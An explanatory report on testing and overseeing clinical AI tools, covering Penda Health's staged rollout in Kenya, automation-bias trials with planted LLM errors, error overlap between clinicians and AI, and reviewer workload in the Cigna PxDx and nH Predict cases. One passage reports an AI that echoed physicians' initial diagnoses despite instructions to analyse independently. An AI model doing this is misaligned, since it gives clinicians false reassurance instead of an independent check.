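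For a visit note or a treatment plan, the reference answer usually has to come from expert reviewers, who should judge the case before seeing the AI's answer. Suppose 20 X-rays show a fracture and the AI finds 16 of them. A doctor who reads the X-rays alone finds the same 16 and three of the four that the AI missed. Measured against her reading, the AI found 16 of 19 fractures, or 84%, close to the true 80%. If she sees the AI's "no fracture" results first and changes her mind about two of those three, the AI appears to have found 16 of 17, or 94%. Those two misses no longer count as AI errors because she has made them too. Controlled trials show that clinicians defer to AI in this way.

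A hospital can't treat users' agreement with a tool as a measure of its accuracy. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* collected 8,406 responses from 33 users of breast-screening software in Moscow, who agreed with the model 79% of the time. Some of them may have agreed because they had seen the model's output. Earlier functional tests were useful because they found serious faults in how the software labelled and displayed its results.

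When a study compares an AI tool only with clinicians and the two disagree, readers can't tell which was wrong. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that 22% of 131 studies of eye-imaging products compared the AI with people and had no other reference standard.

#### When the experts disagree

Two reviewers should judge at least some of the cases independently, so that the hospital can measure how often they agree. For example, two doctors could check the same 100 visit notes for serious errors.

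| | Doctor B finds an error | Doctor B finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A finds an error | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Doctor A finds none | 15 | 55 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two doctors agree on 70 of the 100 notes, but they would agree on about 58 if each had picked 30 notes at random. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance (70 − 58 = 12) by the most possible beyond chance (100 − 58 = 42). Here kappa is 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At least one doctor found an error in 45 notes, but both did in only 15.

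*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a large study of an AI tool in Kenya, reported similar agreement between doctors. Two doctors independently rated each of 1,387 visits, and kappa ranged from 0.22 to 0.29 depending on the type of error, even though the doctors had training and agreed examples of each score.

When two reviewers disagree, a third doctor can settle the disagreement, or the two can discuss their reasons. Discussion sometimes reveals that one of them missed a blood result, which is easy to correct. If both answers are reasonable, the hospital should record the case as uncertain and check whether its conclusion depends on which answer it uses. Korom and colleagues gave each of the two ratings half weight, which avoids forcing a consensus. If reviewers disagree often, the hospital probably needs a narrower question, such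 as whether the drug dose was dangerous, before it collects more ratings.

### A staged launch in Nairobi

The Kenyan tool, AI Consult, went through most of these stages. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built it to check clinicians' work during patient visits. An LLM reads what the clinician has typed and returns a green, yellow or red response. A red response opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can leave her decision unchanged.

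The first version of Penda's tool, launched in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. Penda's quality team then reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases. The team found no unsafe advice in 99 of them, and the other lacked enough documentation to judge. This suggests that unsafe advice wasn't common, but a sample this small could miss rare dangers. If 1% of the tool's outputs were unsafe, a sample of 99 would contain none about 37% of the time. The audit also showed that clinicians often ignored correct advice, and they used the tool in only about 60% of visits.

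The second version ran automatically. Penda had considered checking each case when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but testing showed that by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Testers also found that acknowledging one red alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing, which led to a series of useless pop-ups. Penda fixed both problems before launch. A simulation can reveal faults like these without putting anyone's care at risk. Testers can also plant errors in it to see whether users catch them, which would be unethical with real patients.

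On 30 January 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran silently, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. The pop-ups were apparently making little difference, which Penda could not have known without the comparison group.

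One reason, which staff discovered by watching clinicians at work, was that responses arrived too slowly to be useful when many people used the system at once. Testing before launch had missed this. Penda's engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Managers also coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the group without it.

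That measure counts a clinician's correct rejection of bad advice as a failure, so a hospital that uses it should also have independent reviewers check a sample of the rejected alerts.

Korom and colleagues also had doctors rate a sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. From March to mid-April, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI supplied the model, funded the study, chose the raters and co-wrote the paper. The raters judged the visits from written records, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

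### Turning users' reports into fixes

Users continue to find faults after a tool launches. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how Canvas Medical handled reports about Hyperscribe, an AI scribe built into its health-record system. Hyperscribe listens to a visit and turns the conversation into chart entries such as diagnoses and prescriptions. From September to December 2025, clinicians submitted 107 comments while using it.

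The most common complaint, in 42 comments, was that Hyperscribe failed to produce proper chart entries, for example by reducing a treatment plan to one sentence. Eight comments were about words attributed to the wrong person. In one case, a patient described her father's psychiatric problems and the scribe recorded them as hers. Engineers traced the problem to vague instructions for identifying speakers. They rewrote the instructions and switched to speech-recognition software that was better at telling voices apart, and similar complaints fell to two. Other comments led to clearer recording buttons or to training for users who had misunderstood a feature.

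Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. These are shares of comments, so they don't show how often Hyperscribe made mistakes. The percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. The users were early adopters, who may be unusually patient or skilled, and some may have stopped reporting errors they had learned to work around. Canvas funded the study, which did not measure what happened to patients.

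Counting comments also gives every fault the same weight. One of the study's examples of an issue needing longer investigation was one patient's data contaminating another's, for unclear reasons. A single fault like that could matter more than 20 complaints about the pause button.

Canvas tested seven versions of Hyperscribe on 823 cases, using scoring criteria that clinicians had written. The median score rose from 84% to 95%. It stayed almost the same across the first four versions, which included changes to instructions and structure, then rose when the company switched to newer underlying models. Clinicians spent 919 hours writing and checking the criteria, and computing cost about $25,000.

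An LLM applied the criteria, and Canvas reused the same cases for every version. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns against relying on an AI judge's scores alone when those scores also guided the changes. It cites an experiment in which a new instruction reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points when scored by one AI judge but by 13.1 when scored by another. The same instruction reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. It is safer to keep some cases hidden from the developers and to have independent reviewers compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which.

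### Whether testing prevents harm

These examples show that staged testing finds faults. Fixing some of them plausibly spared patients harm, since a model that labels every kidney as obstructed could have led to needless invasive tests. But clinicians might have noticed such an obvious fault within days. None of the studies compared patients at hospitals that tested a tool in stages with patients at hospitals that launched it without staged testing. Published accounts may also be unrepresentative, because a team that abandons a tool after a silent trial has less reason to write about it.

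Thorough testing doesn't guarantee that a tool will help, either. Days after the first Penda study ended, a randomised trial of AI Consult began at 16 of its clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool again led to better notes and more appropriate written treatment plans. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. At some clinics, the two groups of clinicians saw very different numbers of patients. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not establish a benefit, and any benefit is probably modest.

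Other tools have had similar results. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that many AI early warning systems have not reduced deaths and only a few randomised trials have tested such systems in use. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection* found that few studies of sepsis in intensive care had tested models in real clinical work.

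The Kenyan trial found no serious harm caused by the tool. But a panel reviewed 1,000 of the responses behind red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The audit of the first version had found none, though it was a tenth of the size and did not focus on red alerts.

Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If the tool seriously harmed one patient in 5,000, there would be a 39% chance of no such harm among the 4,693 patients analysed in the trial's AI group. At the same rate, the tool would harm about 80 patients across Penda's 400,000 visits a year.

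## Do clinicians catch the AI's mistakes? Evidence from controlled trials

A hospital that relies on clinicians to check an AI tool needs to know how many of the tool's errors will still reach patients. That number is the AI errors clinicians would also have made on their own, plus those they would have avoided on their own but accept because of the AI's output. If clinicians also overrule some correct outputs, those mistakes add to the total number of errors that reach patients.

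Suppose a tool gives 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong. A clinician working alone would judge 60 of those 100 cases correctly. After seeing the AI's answers, she gives up 20 of those correct judgements, so 60 of the AI's errors get through. In the 900 cases where the AI is right, she would make 180 mistakes alone but makes only 10 with its help. These figures are invented to show what a trial needs to measure.

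| | Errors when the AI is right (900 cases) | Errors when the AI is wrong (100 cases) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| AI alone | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Clinician reviewing the AI | 10 | 60 | 70 |

The clinician and the AI together make fewer errors in total than either would alone. But when the AI is wrong, she makes 60 errors with its help and 40 without it, and the extra 20 come from automation bias. The pair would also lose their advantage over the AI alone if she overruled 50 correct outputs instead of 10, because they would then make 110 errors.

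A trial that reports only total accuracy can't show whether clinicians catch the AI's errors. Researchers have to look separately at the cases where the AI is wrong, and some plant errors in the advice to make sure there are enough of these cases.

### Physicians given faulty advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran a randomised trial of this kind in Pakistan from June to August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had each completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from the LLM GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations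 for three of the cases. The other half got error-free recommendations.

Physicians who received the faulty advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. For the physicians' top diagnosis alone, the difference was 18 points.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three had faulty advice. If scores on the other three were unaffected, the loss on the cases with faulty advice was about 28 points. This is an inference, not a reported result. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors had no effect on participants who didn't consult it, the loss among those who did would be nearer 40 points.

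The scores measure reasoning as well as the final answer. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. A 28-point loss therefore doesn't mean that 28 more patients in 100 would get the wrong diagnosis.

The control group also had AI advice, so the trial doesn't show that physicians did worse with a sometimes faulty AI than they would have without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that does make this comparison. Correct AI advice greatly improved their accuracy, while incorrect advice pushed it significantly below its level without AI. This matches the invented example, where the clinician makes fewer errors overall but more when the AI is wrong.

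Qazi's trial can't show that physicians defer to AI more than to other sources, because no group got the same errors from a person or a textbook. Physicians would probably also do worse after bad advice from a respected colleague. A hospital that expects its physicians to filter out an AI's errors has a problem either way. Whether the effect is specific to AI matters more for choosing a remedy. If any wrong information has this effect, teaching physicians about LLMs may help less than giving them an independent way to check a claim.

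#### How much experience helps

The best-known earlier experiment suggests that experience gives only partial protection. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

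| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the others, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. A test using only correct suggestions would not have shown this difference between the groups.

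The percentages probably don't apply to ordinary practice. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine. A real product that got 30% of its ratings wrong might also lose its users' trust within weeks.

### Training, warnings and traffic lights

Twenty hours of training didn't prevent the losses in Qazi's first trial. It may have reduced them, but every participant had the training, so the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

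Part of the difficulty may be that people can't tell when an AI has misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then had them rank the possible diagnoses in a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they noticed that it had changed their minds but apparently couldn't tell whether their answers had improved. The study used only one case, and practising doctors may be better than second-year students at judging whether an AI has helped them.

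General advice to be careful doesn't help a doctor decide which output to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to provide that help in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Both groups received the same faulty advice, but one also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a confidence rating and a red, orange or green signal for each recommendation.

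The signal came from three LLMs, listed in the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each one rated its confidence in the recommendation, and the researchers' software compared the average with ChatGPT's usual test accuracy. The signal was red if the average was below that accuracy, orange if it was above it but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 70%, 80% and 90% would average 80% and turn the signal red.

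Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small. If the entire 7.6-point gain came from the three faulty cases, it would be about 15 points on each, or roughly half of the loss inferred from the first trial. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different physicians and a different version of ChatGPT.

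The signal may work less well on errors that an LLM makes by itself. The researchers planted the errors in the trial, so the rating models were not tested on ChatGPT's own mistakes. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, also generated the recommendations. It might have rated a mistake of its own highly, and the other two raters might have made the same mistake. A green light on a wrong answer could then make a physician less careful than no light at all. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so a hospital can't tell from the result whether it needs both.

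Another option is to tell clinicians whether their decisions were correct, so they can learn from the results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed 74 studies and found that people tended to work better with AI when researchers gave them this feedback. The evidence is tentative, since the studies differed in other ways too. In hospitals, such feedback is often slow or missing. For example, a doctor who sends a patient home may never hear that the diagnosis was wrong.

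### Better than the clinician, but not better than the AI

Clinicians may still do better with AI than without it, despite automation bias. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023, in medicine and many other fields. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

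Combining people with the AI improved on both when people were the better of the two, but gave worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In one set of experiments, people classified images of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

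LLMs now often do better than physicians on written cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) provided an early sign of this. In its randomised trial, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on the same cases by itself.

Later studies found that physicians do gain from AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial, completed in Pakistan in May 2025, in which 58 physicians trained to use LLMs worked with or without one. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the physician's and point out disagreements. The 70 US physicians in the trial saw the AI's analysis either before or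 after giving their own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, see the answer and sources from CORA, an LLM system, and then keep or change their own answer.

| Study | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-trained physicians, Pakistan | 43% | 71% | about 83% |
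| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 83% | about 88% |

The percentages aren't comparable between studies because the cases and scoring differed. In each study, physicians did clearly better with AI than without it but did not beat the AI alone. The gap between the AI and the physicians using it was statistically significant in the Pakistani trial but not in the one by Everett and colleagues.

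The averages also hide some harm. When physicians in the US trial saw the AI's analysis second, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

Pooling the studies doesn't yet give a more precise answer. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. Just two had comparable figures for diagnostic accuracy, and their combined result was compatible with anything from severe harm to enormous benefit.

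#### What happened when CORA was wrong

Chanda and colleagues published enough detail to redo the table of 1,000 invented outputs with real data. The counts below are calculated from their figures and cover 736 decisions.

| | Errors when CORA was right (644 decisions) | Errors when CORA was wrong (92 decisions) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| CORA alone | 0 | 92 | 92 |
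| Physician after seeing CORA | 67 | 61 | 128 |

Physicians ended with the wrong answer in 61 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, so they caught about a third of its errors. They had been wrong from the start in 44 of the 61 and had switched from a correct answer in the other 17. They were much more likely to give up a correct answer when they thought one of CORA's sources supported the wrong one, which is relevant to whether explanations help.

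The physicians also rejected a lot of good advice. In 171 decisions they were wrong at first and CORA was right, but they switched to the right answer in only 110. The 61 missed corrections are the main reason the physicians did worse than CORA alone.

Making physicians more sceptical of all the AI's output could therefore backfire. If a stern warning halved how often these physicians changed their answers to match CORA's, it would prevent eight or nine of the 17 errors they made by switching, but it would also prevent 55 of the 110 corrections. That might still be worthwhile if the prevented errors were far more dangerous than the ones left uncorrected, but a warning that flags only doubtful outputs would be much better.

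These results don't justify removing the physician. One study used multiple-choice questions, and the other two used written cases in which somebody had already taken the history, examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. A physician in a clinic has to do all of that, and may notice that a patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* similarly points out that most randomised trials have used fixed written cases or structured tasks instead of consultations that unfold as the doctor talks to the patient. Being able to ask the patient another question might help physicians catch more errors, but the pressure of a busy clinic could make them catch fewer.

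### When clinician and AI fail on the same cases

A reviewer can catch an error only if she would not make it herself. If two reviewers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 1% of cases. But if they both fail on the same difficult 10%, the second reviewer adds nothing.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this overlap in errors before adopting an LLM. Clinicians would record their diagnoses without seeing the LLM's, the hospital would run the LLM on the same information, and reviewers would score both against a reference answer. In an illustrative audit of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the LLM in 60, and both in 15.

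| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinician is wrong in 95 of every 1,000 cases and the AI in 75. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about seven. In the audit, both are wrong in 15, slightly more than twice as many. The clinician could still catch up to 60 of the AI's 75 errors, provided she doesn't abandon a correct judgement because the AI disagrees.

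The same calculation on the figures from Chanda and colleagues also shows an overlap. If the physicians' first answers had been unrelated to CORA's, both would have been wrong in about 27 of the 736 decisions, but both were wrong in 44. Physicians working alone were wrong 27% of the time when CORA was right and 48% of the time when CORA was wrong, which is when the safety check depends on their judgement.

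Clinicians and AI can be expected to make some of the same mistakes, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of screening mammograms in which lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI. LLMs may also share human blind spots because they learn from text that people wrote. For example, a poor textbook description of a rare disease could mislead both clinicians and LLMs.

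But overlap is rarely complete, and people and LLMs seem to differ more from each other than LLMs do among themselves. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Combining diagnoses from people and AI models was more accurate than using either group's alone, because their errors were different enough to cancel out. This suggests that physicians' poor performance when reviewing AI isn't inevitable. They often have something to add, but they lose some of it when they see the AI's answer, and they fail to use some of what the AI offers.

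A hospital would need a lot of cases to show that a clinician's and an AI's errors overlap little. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a tool if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. By their calculation, even a clinician and an AI whose errors were unrelated would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases, because the estimate would be too imprecise. With 20,000 cases, they would pass 60% of the time. Few hospitals could afford to have experts determine the right answer in that many cases, but a smaller audit could still reveal a large overlap, or a type of case where both regularly fail.

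### Judging first or seeing the AI first

Asking a clinician to record her judgement before she sees the AI's seems an obvious way to protect her judgement. Amoei and colleagues recommend either this or having the clinician and the AI judge in parallel. The hospital also needs this record to measure overlap, because once a clinician has seen the AI's answer, nobody can tell what she would have decided without it.

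The trial evidence doesn't show that clinicians make better decisions when they judge a case before seeing the AI's output. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that most affect a patient, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies, also found larger gains when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they judged first. Less experienced clinicians gained more than senior ones.

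One explanation is that people are reluctant to change an answer once they have committed to it. If the AI is usually right, that reluctance prevents more good changes than bad ones. Clinicians will then be more accurate on average when they see the AI's answer first, even if judging first makes them better at catching its errors. Neither the trial nor the review settles whether it does. To find out, researchers would need to plant the same AI errors in both orders and compare how many the clinicians caught.

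Clinicians can be misled by an AI's mistakes even when they judge the case first. Every physician in the dermatology study answered before seeing CORA's answer, but they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers for which CORA gave a different, wrong answer.

Whether the physician or the AI goes first can affect the AI's answers too. In a sample of 58 cases from their trial, Everett and colleagues checked how often the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's initial ones. It did so in 3% of cases when the AI went first, but in 48% when it had already received the physician's answers. Those answers influenced the AI at times even though the researchers had told it to analyse the case independently. An AI that repeats a physician's mistaken diagnosis gives her false reassurance, since she may take its agreement for a second opinion.

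The hospital's software can solve this problem fairly simply by sending the AI only the facts of the case and holding back the clinician's opinion until the AI has answered. The two judgements are then independent, whichever one the clinician reads first. The separation may still be incomplete, because a referral note or an order for a particular test can reveal what the clinician suspects.

When a clinician and the AI disagree, Amoei and colleagues suggest sending the case to a second clinician who hasn't seen either answer. In at least 140 of the 1,000 cases in their illustrative audit, the two would disagree about whether the usual answer was right, so the second clinician would have substantial extra work. A hospital could limit these second reviews to decisions where a mistake would be dangerous or hard to reverse.

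### Whether rarer errors are harder to catch

The trials that planted errors used many of them. In Qazi's first trial, half of the recommendations were wrong for the physicians who got faulty advice, and in the mammography experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. A hospital would be unlikely to keep using a tool that erred this often. Reviewers may be less alert to the rarer errors of a better tool.

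Research outside clinical AI suggests that people are more likely to miss something when it is rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal ones, without any AI advice. The students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells as those cells became less common, and missed 51% of them when only one cell in ten was cancerous.

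When Epping and colleagues combined the answers of seven students by majority vote, the group appeared to miss an even larger share of the rare cells than individuals did. If each person is more likely than not to miss a cell, the majority will usually miss it too. A hospital that has a second reviewer check the first should therefore not assume that their mistakes will cancel out.

Other experiments more closely resemble reviewing an AI's work. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched images for a letter while a mock AI drew boxes around possible targets. As the boxes became more accurate, people did better overall but accepted more of the wrong boxes. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave people work done by AI agents, some of it with hidden defects. Just after a visible failure by the agent, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects. When the agent completed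 one task correctly in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an obvious mistake makes people careful only briefly. Neither experiment involved clinicians, who have more training and more at stake than the participants.

A more accurate AI will usually be safer, even if reviewers become less alert. Suppose the tool in the first example made 20 errors per 1,000 outputs instead of 100, but the share the clinician missed rose from 60% to 90%. The errors reaching patients would fall from 60 to 18 per 1,000 outputs. But the clinician would catch only two, down from 40, and the hospital would be relying almost entirely on the AI.

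The benefit can disappear if the hospital responds to a more accurate tool by using it for many more decisions. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while applications triple, so harmful approvals rise by half.

Practice with known answers may keep reviewers more alert. Epping and colleagues added images with feedback to the normal work on a crowdsourcing platform for medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the normal images throughout. People missed fewer of them when they made up 50% of the feedback images than when they made up 20%. A hospital could similarly give clinicians practice cases with a high share of AI errors and immediately tell them which errors they missed. This might also make clinicians reject more correct outputs, so the hospital would need to count those too.

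Measuring how well clinicians catch rare errors is harder. If 2% of practice cases contain an error, a hospital needs 1,000 cases to get 20 errors, and reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than 33 hours. If 30% contained an error, about 67 cases would be enough, but clinicians would probably catch a larger share of the errors than they do in ordinary work.

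## Human review under real workloads

The physicians in Qazi's first trial had 75 minutes for six cases, or more than 12 minutes each, and faulty advice still lowered their scores. People who review software output as their job often have much less time.

### How much time a reviewer has

Insurers employ doctors, usually called medical directors, to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. According to court testimony in a case involving the insurer Aetna, cited by ProPublica, one medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year. A doctor who worked 2,000 hours a year and did nothing else would have 12 minutes for each case. The table shows how the time per case falls as the volume rises.

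| Cases per reviewer | Most time available per case |
|---|---|
| 10,000 a year | 12 minutes |
| 10,000 a month | 1 minute |
| 60,000 a month | 10 seconds |

A doctor properly checking a case might spend one minute reading the request, four finding the relevant notes and test results, two comparing them with the coverage rules, and three deciding and writing down the reason. These times are illustrative guesses, and a cancer case could take an hour. At ten minutes each, a doctor could check 48 cases in an eight-hour day without a break. If 480 cases arrive each day, the insurer needs ten doctors, or one doctor and a reliable way to choose the 48 cases that most need review.

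### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system that the US insurer Cigna had used for more than a decade. PxDx checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for the procedure. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director for denial.

According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. At that speed, the denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time, whereas ten minutes on each would have taken 50,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 150 doctors.

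Cigna called ProPublica's reporting biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's PxDx review* adds that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and that it only matches codes, without algorithms or AI. The company also said that a physician individually reviews each remaining claim and receives no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*.

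Cigna is right that PxDx isn't clinical AI as defined here, because it doesn't learn from data. It is still relevant because a doctor's signature was supposed to be the safeguard, as it is for many AI tools. If the 300,000 denials were the 6% of claims left out of the 94% figure, the software checked about five million claims in those two months. These figures measure how many claims reached a doctor, but the main criticism is about how carefully the doctor looked at them.

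Cigna also pointed out that patients had already received the care, so a denial affected only who paid. That makes a mistaken denial less dangerous, but it can still be expensive. One patient, Nick van Terheyden, got a $350 bill for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

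Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, the company would hear little about its mistakes, even if there were many.

#### The lawsuits against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They allege that its doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims at once "without meaningful medical review", according to the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025).

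At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the surviving claims concern unfair competition and fiduciary duty, the obligation to manage a health plan in its members' interests. Drozd dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He also found that three of the plaintiffs had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports.

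Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two of the original six. That month, both sides proposed a timetable in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) under which they would argue until March 2027 over whether the two can represent everyone affected. The trial date was 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. The dismissals and surviving claims do not establish how carefully Cigna's doctors reviewed the denials.

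### nH Predict and the length of rehabilitation

nH Predict is closer to clinical AI. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of post-acute care she will need. This is care after a hospital stay, for example in a skilled nursing facility. The tool belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer.

Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes the case of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company had used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. Potter is a former insurance executive who now campaigns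 against the industry, but his account largely follows the complaint and press reports.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that runs naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

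#### The "90% error rate"

The complaint over nH Predict alleges that about 90% of denials were overturned when patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. In 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody reconsidered the other 9,980, so these figures don't measure how many of those were wrong. News stories and social media posts often misreport the 90% figure as nH Predict's overall error rate.

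Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate across all denials could be well below 90%. It could still be high, because frail patients may have been too ill to appeal. The reversals are a good reason to review a random sample of the other denials, but they don't show how many of those were wrong.

#### What the court has decided

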